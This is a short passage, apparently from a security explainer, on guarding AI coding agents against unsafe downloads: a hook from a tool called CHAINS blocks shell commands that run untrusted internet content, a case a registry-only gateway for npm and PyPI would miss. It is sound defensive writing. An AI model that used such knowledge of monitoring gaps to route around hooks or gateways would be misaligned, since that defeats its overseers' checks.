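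Some actions are visible only from inside the agent's software, though. Another hook from CHAINS analyses shell commands and blocks those that would run untrusted content straight from the internet. These commands may not involve a package registry, so a gateway that filters only npm and PyPI would miss them. For ordinary packages, a company could let the agent's software correct names and versions, and leave the final decision to block a package to a gateway that handles every download.
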